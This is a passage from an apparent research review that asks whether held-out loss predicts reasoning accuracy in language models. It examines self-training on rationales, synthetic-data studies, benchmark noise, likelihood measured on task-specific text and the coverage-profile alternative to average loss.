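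The fit is weaker partly because accuracy on some benchmarks started to improve late. On MMLU and GSM8K, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, so above that threshold a lower loss didn't bring higher accuracy. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that some abilities appear only below a certain loss. Such a threshold can't explain why the bootstrapped models stopped improving, because their scores had already risen before they levelled off.

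The comparison is also limited in scope. Du and colleagues' own models all shared the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture, and differed mainly in size and length of training. Adding rationales changes the training text, which they kept fixed. They caution that losses from models trained on different corpora are not directly comparable.

### Choosing a method by loss alone

The synthetic-data study by Kim and colleagues is closer to the question because it varies the training data and includes rationales in it. They used held-out loss as a proxy for general ability because it changes smoothly and has predicted benchmark results in earlier work. They wanted to train the best 300-million-parameter model they could, with no limit on training compute.

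They compared three ways of adding synthetic text, all written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the simplest, the model rewrote each document in the style of a Wikipedia article up to 32 times, and they shuffled the rewrites into the training data. In the second, they joined all the rewrites of a document and the original into one long "megadoc". In the third, they lengthened the original document by inserting rationales between its parts. All three also mixed in the unaltered documents.

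| Training text | Held-out loss | Data efficiency | Gain in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents only | 3.55 | 1.00 | – |
| With 32 separate rephrases per document | 3.41 | 1.48 | 5% |
| With the 32 rephrases joined to the original | about 3.37 | 1.64 | 6% |
| With rationales at 32 points | about 3.34 | 1.80 | 9% |

Data efficiency is the factor by which one would have to enlarge the real data to reach the same loss without synthetic text. Kim and colleagues calculate it from an earlier scaling law, in which loss approaches 1.89 as data grows and the excess shrinks with the 0.23 power of the amount of data. For separate rephrases this gives

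((3.55 − 1.89) / (3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47

which matches the published figure apart from rounding. (The loss of 3.37 in the table comes from running the same calculation backwards.) Because data efficiency is only another way of expressing the loss, it adds no separate evidence that the models became more capable.

The accuracy results add evidence that held-out loss is a sound guide. Kim and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of passes and the share of synthetic text only by held-out loss. When they then ran the benchmarks, the four methods ranked in the same order by accuracy as by loss. The improvement also extended to other kinds of text. The best megadoc method lowered loss by 0.24 nats more than separate rephrases did on Python code, and by 0.08 nats more on Wikipedia articles.

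It is less clear how much of the gain came from the rationales themselves. With joined rephrases or inserted rationales, the model could train for about five times as many steps before it began to overfit. When Kim and colleagues trained models on either kind of data with the settings that suited separate rephrases, the loss was still lower, but the advantage no longer grew with the amount of synthetic text.

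A larger limitation is that the student didn't write its own rationales. The model that wrote them had about 27 times as many parameters and had trained on far more text. The student's loss and accuracy could have improved together because of that model's extra knowledge, which a model training on its own output wouldn't have. Kim and colleagues worry about this more for rationales than for rephrases.

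They offer several replies. When they trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on the same synthetic text, all three methods lowered its loss by at least 0.06 nats more than they had for the smaller student. If the methods only made up for a weak student, the benefit should have shrunk. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own rephrases of a small set of articles. Its accuracy on questions about the articles improved by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% when it trained repeatedly on the originals. In the same experiments, rephrases by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave no meaningful benefit and sometimes did harm. These replies make it plausible that a capable model can teach itself, but they don't show that its accuracy would rise as its loss fell.

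The choice of benchmarks also limits the result. Kim and colleagues averaged accuracy over ARC Easy, PIQA and SciQ. In PIQA, a model chooses which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal, and SciQ consists of science exam questions. Few of the questions in these benchmarks require several steps of reasoning, and a model can choose an answer without writing out a solution. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt explain in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) that the usual test for ARC's harder questions takes the completion with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. If Kim and colleagues scored their benchmarks this way, accuracy was itself a comparison of likelihoods, and we should expect it to follow loss fairly closely. By contrast, solving a GSM8K problem means writing a chain of correct steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

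### All-or-nothing scoring

People who trust held-out loss can explain some of the cases in which loss improves but accuracy does not. One explanation is that some answers need many correct tokens in a row. If a model gets each of n tokens right with probability p, its accuracy is roughly p^n. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this approximation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to argue that steady improvement in p can look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

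The same arithmetic applies to a word problem with eight steps. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of solving the problem rises from 0.4% to 1.7%, which a small test could easily miss. The same 0.1 improvement per step, from 0.8 to 0.9, raises the chance of solving the problem from 17% to 43%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, the ability to produce long answers seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models were right slightly more often than chance.

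The choice of scoring method doesn't explain every case where improvement begins late. Du and colleagues repeated their MMLU test using the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually. That probability still stayed near the guessing level until loss fell to about 2.2. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

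The p^n formula gives only limited support to Ruan and colleagues' suggestion that coarse scoring hid later gains on few-shot MATH. Since p = exp(−loss per token), accuracy is roughly exp(−n · loss). Equal reductions in loss then multiply accuracy by equal factors, so the gains in percentage points should grow until accuracy approaches 100%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore makes accuracy rise slowly at first and then faster, whereas MATH accuracy rose first and then flattened.

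The fine-tuned MATH test is also scored all-or-nothing, yet it showed a gain in round four. This scoring may have helped hide a small improvement in the few-shot test, but something else must explain why the two tests gave different results.

### Familiarity with the task

A likelier reason is that few-shot scores also depend on how well a model picks up a task from its prompt, and some models have had more practice at this than others. To measure the effect of such practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared base models trained before November 2023 with those trained after it, using 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

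The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which for GSM8K was about 600,000 mathematics examples from other sources. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from chance. They also recreated a gap of 22 points on GSM8K by fine-tuning only some of the older models, then removed it by fine-tuning all the older models.

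Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that researchers should give models equal practice before comparing them. Late starts also became less marked as models practised more, even on MMLU, where changing the scoring method had not been enough. This supports the idea that loss can track an ability that a few-shot test doesn't bring out. But 600,000 worked examples also teach mathematics, so equal scores afterwards could mean that the models were equally able all along, or that the extra training made up for a real difference.

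Familiarity with the task explains the few-shot MATH results well. The bootstrapped models showed no round-four gain when they learned the task from a prompt, but did show one after training on MATH problems. Familiarity explains the GSM8K results less well, because fine-tuned accuracy levelled off after round two even though every model had received the same practice. If, as Ruan and colleagues suggest, more training on mathematical pages does little for easy word problems, then the accuracy test was sound and lower loss was a poor guide to this skill.

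### Noise in small benchmarks

Benchmark scores also vary for reasons unrelated to ability. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compares this variation with the differences researchers want to detect. Its signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar models, divided by the group's average. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few saved copies, again divided by the average. The ratio of signal to noise measures how easily a benchmark separates good models from bad ones.

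They calculated this ratio for models with 1 billion parameters trained on 25 corpora. They also checked how often models with 150 million parameters ranked pairs of corpora in the same order as the larger models. For both tests they compared the usual accuracy score with bits per byte, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Small and large models agree, accuracy | Small and large models agree, bits per byte |
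|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst of the 25 models was barely larger than the usual fluctuation in a single model's score, and rankings by small models were no better than chance. Small models' accuracy is hardest to measure on benchmarks that demand multi-step reasoning, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues tested their small models on easy questions.

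The improvement with bits per byte is the strongest argument for preferring likelihood in small experiments. But Heineman and colleagues define agreement using the same measure to rank both the small and the large models, so the 90% agreement for MATH means that likelihood in small models predicts likelihood in large ones. It doesn't show whether models with better likelihood also solve more problems. The measure also uses the benchmark's own answers, while Ruan and colleagues measured likelihood on held-out web pages.

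Adding more questions to a benchmark doesn't always improve its signal-to-noise ratio. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a better ratio than the full exam. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging scores over a model's last few saved copies helped more consistently. It raised agreement between small and large models from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues' main plots don't have this benefit because they use each run's best score.

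Noise can easily make a small gain look like a plateau. Suppose the true gain in few-shot MATH accuracy from round four was half a point, and noise in the measured gain had a standard deviation of one point. The measured gain would then be zero or negative about 31% of the time. Noise is a weaker explanation for the plateau in fine-tuned GSM8K, where Ruan and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers to each question as well as over repeated runs. They could still have missed a small gain, but this was one of their most careful measurements.

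### Why a decline is harder to explain than a plateau

Few-shot GSM8K accuracy fell over the bootstrap rounds while likelihood improved. All-or-nothing scoring can't produce this result by itself. It can make a gain in accuracy too small to see, but in the formula above, accuracy always rises when loss on the solution's tokens falls.

Noise is less likely to explain a steady decline than a plateau, because it can flatten a curve by cancelling one expected gain but has to push several measurements in the same direction to produce a steady decline. If four rounds had the same true accuracy and independent errors, their scores would fall strictly from round to round only once in 24 attempts. If true accuracy were rising, as the view implies, the odds would be lower still. Averaging five training runs per round makes each error smaller but doesn't change the one-in-24 figure for rounds with equal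 true accuracy.

A chance of one in 24 is small but not negligible, especially since Ruan and colleagues report results for several benchmarks and prompts. The errors also may not be independent, because each round trains on rationales from the previous round's model. An early model that happened to be weak could therefore lower every later score. Repeating the whole sequence from the warm start several times would show whether the decline recurs.

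Unequal familiarity is the most promising of the three explanations, because the decline disappeared after fine-tuning. But only the rationales differed between rounds, so it isn't clear why later models should be less familiar with the test. Their rationales may have drifted away from the style of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the reasoning in the prompt's examples, but the experiment doesn't test this. The errors that Ruan and colleagues print look more like misread questions than trouble with the format, and fine-tuning on thousands of word problems could fix either.

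Fine-tuning each model on increasing numbers of GSM8K problems could tell these causes apart. If a few dozen problems removed the decline, the unfamiliar format would be the more likely cause. If it took thousands, the models had probably lost some ability to understand the questions.

Loss on general web text did rise with bootstrapping, so a defender of likelihood can still argue that researchers could have used it as a warning. This defence is reasonable, but it requires researchers to know in advance which text to measure.

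## The case that likelihood must be measured on the right text

Some researchers who distrust loss on general text still expect likelihood to predict reasoning if the held-out text resembles the task. Ideally, they would also measure it mainly on the tokens that determine whether an answer is right. They think an average over a general corpus can mislead because most of its tokens have little to do with the skill being tested.

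### Which tokens improve

Suppose a worked solution to a word problem is 500 tokens long, but only 50 are decisive, meaning a mistake in any of them would spoil the answer. These might be numbers, operation signs, or words like "each" and "left". The rest are filler, such as "Next, we can see that". If the model's losses on the decisive tokens add up to 8 nats, its chance of getting all of them right is exp(−8), or about 0.03%.

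Further training then lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per token on average, or 5 nats over the whole solution. If the entire reduction falls on filler, the model has only learned to phrase things more like the reference solution, and its chance of getting every decisive token right is still 0.03%. If all of it falls on the decisive tokens, their losses add up to 3 nats and the chance rises to exp(−3), or about 5%. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the chance of success differs by a factor of about 150.

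This example counts only one way of writing the solution, and a real model may reach the answer another way. The problem gets worse in a general corpus, where decisive steps are rarer. If one token in a thousand belongs to a calculation, an improvement of 0.1 nats on each of those tokens lowers the average loss over the corpus by only 0.0001 nats. Slightly worse predictions on recipes or sports reports could easily offset that gain.

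### The probability of correct answers

One way to choose more relevant text is to use the benchmark's own answers. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models can show which training corpus is best for a larger one. The study used 1,050 models, trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. For every pair of corpora, it checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which corpus produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right half the time.

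Ranking corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus about 80% of the time, based on average scores across ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking them by the probability that small models gave to the correct answers took much less compute. With 0.01% of the compute used to train the large model, this method identified the better corpus more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests. Ranking by accuracy had been little better than guessing on the programming tests, because they were too hard for the small models.

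The same approach failed on mathematics. On GSM8K and MATH, the small models' probabilities barely helped predict which corpus would give the larger model higher accuracy, though they predicted more than 80% of the time which corpus would make it assign higher probability to the correct answers. Noise may explain the difference. Heineman and colleagues found that GSM8K scores barely separate corpora at this model size, so there may have been no stable ranking to predict. The experiment therefore doesn't support the case for task-specific likelihood on the two benchmarks that matter most here, though it doesn't refute it either.

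It is also unclear what these probabilities measure. In small models, the combined probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much text about the subject the model was trained on. That is useful for choosing a corpus, but a model can assign high probability to text that resembles a solution without being able to solve the problem. At larger sizes, accuracy and measures that penalized probability on wrong answers tended to predict better.

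### Scoring a model on a stronger model's reasoning

Benchmark answers are often short and unlike the text that models train on. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with reasoning traces, the step-by-step solutions that a much stronger model writes. Its method, rBridge, multiplies a small model's loss on each token of a trace by a weight, which is higher when the stronger model was more confident in the token. A strong model should be confident about a necessary step in a calculation but less so about where to start a new line, so the weights should favour tokens that matter to the solution.

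Koh and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. They compared the models after every 250 billion tokens of training, up to 3.75 trillion, and fitted a curve to predict the large model's accuracy from the small model's score. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the large model's accuracy that the curve accounts for.

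| Measure of the small model | GSM8K | MATH (500 problems) | ARC Challenge | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.402 | 0.127 | 0.200 | 0.304 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.166 | 0.485 |
| Loss on reasoning traces, equal weights | 0.947 | 0.864 | 0.950 | 0.867 |
| Loss on reasoning traces, rBridge weights | 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.969 | 0.874 |

Replacing the benchmark's answers with reasoning traces raised the average R² by 0.38, while weighting the tokens added less than 0.01. On the two mathematics benchmarks, the original answers already worked well, probably because they include the intermediate steps. These results favour measuring likelihood on text that contains reasoning, but they give little evidence that one must also pick out the decisive tokens.

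The fits may also make the method look better than it is. Both models generally improved as they trained, so almost any measure that changes smoothly during training would follow the large model's accuracy fairly well. Loss on general held-out text is such a measure, but Koh and colleagues didn't include it in this comparison.

A harder test was to fit the curve on one training corpus and use it on another. rBridge used the score of a 1-billion-parameter model to predict that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the new corpus would solve 8.22% of GSM8K problems, and the larger model solved 8.26%. The prediction was less accurate without the weights, at 9.89%. However, the weights made the MATH prediction slightly worse, and the rBridge prediction for CommonsenseQA was almost ten points too high. This test comes closer to supporting the argument, because the curve still mostly predicted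 accuracy when the training text changed, but it covers only one new corpus.

### Comparing very different models

rBridge did much worse on a more varied set of models. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. They used six hard benchmarks covering competition mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.36 for loss on general web text and 0.33 for rBridge, even though rBridge used worked solutions to the benchmark questions themselves.

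Measuring likelihood on relevant text was therefore not enough to compare these models. This may be partly because model families divide text into tokens differently, which makes per-token losses hard to compare. The models had also gone through different kinds of training after pretraining, which may have changed how they phrase their reasoning.

Patel and colleagues got better results from 80 other statistics computed on the last 1,000 tokens of each solution. These include how often the model's top choice matches the solution's token, with extra weight on rare tokens, how uncertain the model is, and whether the token is among the model's five most likely choices. The best single statistic reached an average correlation of 0.54, and a weighted combination of all 80 reached 0.81. The statistics they selected most often included ones that emphasize rare tokens or points where the model is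 uncertain, which fits the idea that a small share of tokens is the most informative about reasoning.

But most of these statistics are not likelihoods, and choosing among them required accuracy scores. For each test, Patel and colleagues fitted the combination to about 11 of the 18 models on four benchmarks, then used it to rank all 18 on the other two. Models that do well on four hard benchmarks usually do well on two more, so the combination may partly reflect how strong a model is in general.

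### When training changes the mix of text

BoLT changes the text that a model trains on, so a useful measure must keep the same relationship to performance when the training text changes. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. After the switch, a given loss on ordinary held-out text corresponded to a different level of benchmark performance, so a curve fitted before the switch would have given wrong predictions after it.

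Loss on a purpose-written test set kept almost the same relationship to performance. Sun and colleagues had a language model list the concepts and kinds of reasoning behind the questions in 16 benchmarks. They then searched a web corpus for related passages and had the model rewrite these as new questions, explanations and solutions. Copying the benchmarks more closely worked less well. When they compared open models on tests of knowledge, loss on the original questions with the correct answers filled in gave a typical error of about 8.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for loss on the rewritten text. They conclude that the text needs variety as well as relevance.

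General loss can still predict performance when the training data changes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes trained with different methods for getting more out of limited data. When plotted against general held-out loss, the models' average accuracy on five language benchmarks followed a single curve, and so did their loss on the reference answers to a group of harder tasks that included GSM8K. The GSM8K evidence again links one likelihood to another rather than to accuracy, because small and medium-sized models answer almost none of its problems correctly. Still, the results suggest that the choice of text may matter less when training improves a model broadly than when it improves some skills at the expense of others.

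Training on rationales can improve accuracy on some tasks and reduce it on others. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 18 tasks. For each task, they trained one version on answers alone and another on rationales followed by answers. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the tasks, which ranged from sentiment analysis to common-sense questions. They raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K. Gains were generally larger on tasks where the model did badly without rationales.

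Zhu and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the tasks and tested them on three of those tasks. On each of the three, rationales helped or hurt just as they had when the model trained on that task alone. When one change to training raises accuracy on some tasks and lowers it on others, no single loss figure can predict the direction of the change on all of them. The study has limited bearing on self-training, however, because GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that led to correct answers.

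### Did mathematical web pages weaken general reading?

Ruan and colleagues tentatively suggest that few-shot GSM8K accuracy fell because mathematical pages weakened the model's general reading, which fits the same argument. If they are right, FineMath was the wrong text for predicting scores on word problems, which are easy mathematics in everyday language.

The bootstrapped models' worse predictions on DCLM and their errors from misreading questions both support this explanation. It would also explain why few-shot accuracy fell on GSM8K but not on MATH, where many problems are short formal statements. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a milder form of the same effect might have stopped few-shot MATH scores from rising in the last round.

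*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) provides some weak support from outside the experiment. It found that the longer a model trained on one task, the more its performance fell in other domains. That model trained on particular tasks, so the result may not carry over to a broad collection of mathematical web pages.

The explanation accounts less well for the decline from one round to the next. The bootstrapped models trained on far more mathematical text than the warm-start model, which could explain why they predicted general text worse. But the amount of text can't explain why round four did worse on GSM8K than round two, because only the rationales had changed. For the explanation to hold, the later rationales would have to move the model further from everyday language, perhaps by becoming more formulaic, and nobody has tested whether they do.

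Learning more from mathematical pages also doesn't always lower GSM8K scores. In the earlier comparison without rationales, training on fresh FineMath pages gave a much higher score than training on repeated ones. Drawing more rationales per passage in round one improved both FineMath likelihood and GSM8K accuracy. If narrow training is harmful, the benefits of fresh pages and additional rationales must have outweighed the harm in these cases.

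The recovery after fine-tuning is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since models that were just unfamiliar with the test format would recover too. Fine-tuning could also teach the models to handle this kind of problem without making them better at reading other text.

Ruan and colleagues bootstrapped only on FineMath, so their experiments lack a control with general text mixed in. Researchers could repeat the four rounds with the same FineMath pages and add a fixed amount of general web text to each, after removing anything from the web text that looks like a word problem. A comparison run would add the same amount of plain mathematical text instead, to check that any benefit came from general text and not from extra training without rationales. If the rise in DCLM loss and the GSM8K decline both disappeared only in the run with general text, narrow training would be the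 likely cause. If DCLM loss stayed level and few-shot GSM8K still fell, that explanation would be wrong.

### Choosing the text after seeing the results

The main objection is that someone who already knows the benchmark scores can usually find a text on which likelihood tracks them. FineMath loss failed to predict the decline on GSM8K, so DCLM became the relevant text. If DCLM had failed too, a defender could have proposed another corpus. Choosing the text after seeing the scores makes the claim hard to refute and not much use for prediction.

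Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. They reanalysed models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, and compared their scores on a conversational question-answering test. Among models with equal loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama scored higher, but among models with equal loss on computer code, those trained on C4 did. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code and C4 has very little, so a C4 model must be stronger overall to predict code equally well.

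Trying many measures adds to the problem. If Patel and colleagues' 80 statistics had been unrelated to ability and to one another, the best of them would still have had a correlation above 0.5 with accuracy on any one benchmark by chance. It therefore matters that they tested their choices on benchmarks they had left out. The best single statistic had an average correlation of 0.62 when they selected it using all six benchmarks, but 0.54 when they tested it on benchmarks left out of the selection.

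Koh and colleagues tested their curve on a second corpus without refitting it, which offers similar protection. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their text is still "benchmark-informed", because they wrote it from the same benchmarks they used to judge it.

Researchers studying self-training could choose the held-out text before the first round. Worked solutions to GSM8K problems would be a natural choice, but people or an unrelated model should write them. BoLT models learn to write rationales by imitating GPT-4o-mini, so their loss on GPT-4o-mini's solutions could fall just because they had picked up its style.

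A first test could use the models that Ruan and colleagues have already trained. In the loan problem that the round-four model got wrong, a decisive step is adding the original $100 to the $6 of interest. If likelihood on the right tokens tracks reasoning, loss on steps like this should have risen over the rounds while FineMath loss fell. If loss on these steps also fell, that would be strong evidence against the idea.

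Likelihood can fail to track accuracy even when it is measured on the most relevant text. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, loss on GSM8K's own test solutions worsened while single-guess accuracy kept rising. Those solutions are about as close to the task as text can be, so a defender of likelihood would have to attribute the mismatch to how the loss averages over tokens.

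## The case that average likelihood is the wrong statistic for reasoning

Some researchers think the main flaw of loss is that it is an average, even when they measure it on the most relevant text. In their view, a model reasons well if it gives a usable probability to a good solution on nearly every problem, and average loss can be low even when that probability is close to zero on some problems.

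### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this view into mathematics. They take a question x and a full response y drawn from the data, and divide the probability of y under the data by its probability under the model. A ratio of 100 means that the response is 100 times less likely to come from the model than from the data. The average of the logarithm of this ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

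KL = E_data[log r], where r = p_data(y | x) / p_model(y | x)

The model's loss on whole responses equals this KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data. Of two models scored on the same held-out responses, the one with the lower loss therefore has the lower divergence.

The coverage profile uses the same ratio but counts how often it is large:

Cov_N = the probability, over responses from the data, that r ≥ N

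It measures failures of coverage, so lower is better. N is the number of attempts the model will get. If a response is far more than N times too unlikely, N attempts will probably not produce it, and it makes little difference whether the shortfall is a factor of a thousand or a billion. The KL divergence, by contrast, keeps increasing as the shortfall grows.

### A model with worse loss that solves more problems

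Suppose each question has one correct solution, and the data, A, always contain it. Model B gives the correct solution a probability of 1 on 90% of questions and e^−20, about two in a billion, on the other 10%. Its log-ratio is 0 on the 90% and 20 on the 10%, so its KL divergence is 2. Model C gives the correct solution a probability of e^−3, about 5%, on every question, so its log-ratio is always 3 and its KL divergence is also 3.

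| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the data | 2 | 3 |
| Coverage failure at N = 10 | 10% | 100% |
| Coverage failure at N = 100 | 10% | 0% |
| Questions solved with 1 attempt | 90% | 5% |
| Questions solved with 10 attempts | 90% | 40% |
| Questions solved with 100 attempts | 90% | 99.4% |

The natural log of 100 is 4.6, which is above C's log-ratio of 3 but below B's worst value of 20, so with N = 100 samples, B fails on 10% of questions and C on none. C has the worse loss but is the better model to sample from 100 times, provided something can pick out the correct answer.

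B is far better with a single attempt, and C overtakes it only at the 46th attempt. The example is therefore a reason to doubt that loss predicts performance under repeated sampling, but not a reason to distrust loss when a benchmark allows only one answer per question.

### What a low loss guarantees

Loss does put some limit on coverage failures. The quantity log r − 1 + 1/r is never negative, and it is at least log N − 1 whenever r is at least N. Its average over the data can't exceed the KL divergence, because the average of 1/r is the total probability that the model gives to responses found in the data, which is at most one. For N greater than e, it follows that

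Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1) = KL / log(N/e)

At N = 100 the denominator is 3.6, so the bound allows B to fail on up to 55% of questions and C on up to 83%. B actually fails on 10% and C on none. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, so nobody can improve it much without assuming more about the model.

Long responses make the bound much weaker. Token-level losses add up over a response, so a model that is only 0.01 nats per token worse than the data's own distribution has a KL divergence of 10 over 1,000 tokens. To guarantee a coverage failure of at most 10%, the bound then requires N = e^101, a number with 44 digits. Real models need far fewer attempts, which suggests that the KL divergence of a long response is a poor guide to how many samples a problem needs.

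Rare responses cause a similar difficulty. Suppose one response occurs once in 1,000 cases and a training set has 500 examples. The response has a 61% chance of never appearing in training, and if it doesn't appear, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, although the coverage failure is only 0.1%.

### From coverage to solved problems

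Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one that a checker scores highest. If the checker only marks answers right or wrong, the method's success rate is Pass@N. Chen and colleagues connect Pass@N to coverage by arguing that good coverage implies a high Pass@N and vice versa.

Best-of-N sampling works if coverage is good. If the coverage failure at N = 100 is at most one half, about 920 attempts bring the model's success rate to within the coverage failure plus one percentage point of the data's success rate. More than 100 attempts are needed because a response that is 100 times too rare could easily fail to appear in 100 samples.

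The converse is weaker, because poor coverage only guarantees that best-of-N sampling falls short on *some* task. The proof builds that task by counting as correct only the responses to which the model gives far too little probability. On another task, such responses might be other wordings of solutions the model already writes, so poor coverage need not reduce accuracy on GSM8K.

The data must also contain good solutions. If only one response in ten is correct, a model that fails to cover 2% of all responses could miss a fifth of the correct ones, because that 2% could consist entirely of correct responses.

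### Falling loss with worsening coverage

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on a puzzle where they knew the data's exact probabilities. A small transformer receives a list of connections in a graph and has to write a path from a start node to a target node through eight layers of four nodes each. Only one node leads onwards in six of the layers, but an odd-numbered and an even-numbered node both do in the other two, so there are four valid paths.

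For each graph, the data always use one particular path. In 90% of the graphs, the path takes an odd node in odd-numbered layers and an even node in even-numbered ones. In the other 10% it does the opposite. The graph determines which rule applies, but working it out requires a calculation over half of all the nodes, which proved too hard for the model to learn. The researchers first trained the model on an equal mixture of both kinds of graph and a third kind with randomly chosen paths, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture.

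During fine-tuning, KL divergence fell steadily, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model moved probability towards the more common rule. KL divergence and coverage predicted Pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has narrowed the choice to two paths but can't determine which rule applies. If it gives each path a probability of 0.5, its KL divergence is 0.69. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, matching how often each rule occurs, the divergence falls to 0.33, the lowest possible without knowing the rule. Accuracy with one attempt rises from 50% to 82%. But the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct falls from 99.9% to 96.5%, because the model now samples the less common path less often.

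The 90/10 split is the best prediction the model can make, but the even split is better for searching. Because the task was designed to produce this conflict, the experiment shows that loss and coverage can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do in ordinary training.

A second experiment varied the path length, with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and target. Most graphs were easy, but 5% followed a rule too hard to learn, and each extra layer added to the loss on those graphs. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage hardly changed. Comparing losses on whole solutions could thus make a model look much worse at long problems than at short ones, even if it failed on the same small share of both.

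### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Researchers usually save several checkpoints, or copies of the model at different points in training, and keep the one with the lowest held-out loss. In the graph experiment, this method selected a checkpoint with poor Pass@N. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament instead. They compare each checkpoint with every other and count the held-out responses to which the other assigns at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest count in any of these comparisons, and they keep the checkpoint with the lowest score.

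The tournament needs only the models' probabilities, and the lower score wins. In the example above, C gives the correct solution a far higher probability than B does on 10% of questions, and B gives it about 20 times the probability C does on the other 90%. With N = 100, B scores 10% and C scores zero, so C wins. With N = 10, C scores 90% and B wins. Anyone using this method must first decide how many attempts the finished model will get.

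In the graph experiment, choosing checkpoints by tournament gave better Pass@N than choosing the one with the lowest loss. The tournament's theoretical guarantee is looser. For N = 100, one version guarantees that the winner's coverage failure at 1,000 is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: the best candidate's failure at 10, an allowance of 0.1, and a sampling error that shrinks with more held-out data. A tournament also can't reveal a weakness that all the checkpoints share, such as misreading the same kind of word problem.

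### Equal loss, unequal results

Older evidence comes from models with nearly the same loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. The text came from a known random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then tested whether a simple classifier could read facts about a sentence's grammatical structure from the models' internal representations.

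| Model | Loss | Accuracy, first task | Accuracy, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm the representations | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

In ordinary training, accuracy also kept rising after the loss stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. Liu and colleagues link these differences to flatness, which is how little the loss changes when the model's weights shift slightly. On a third task, the ordinary model was more than twice as flat as the deliberately harmed one and scored 5.5 points higher.

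The lookup table counts against both coverage and average loss. Its predictions are exactly right, so any statistic computed from them would be perfect, yet it did worst. The experiment suggests that predictions alone may not determine how well a model adapts to a new task. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning, because the models never wrote out a solution.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) tests something closer to reasoning, and its results partly support likelihood as a predictor. It compares dense models, which use all their weights on every token, with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. At the same held-out perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models answered more factual questions correctly, but did about as well as the dense models on common-sense and mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH.

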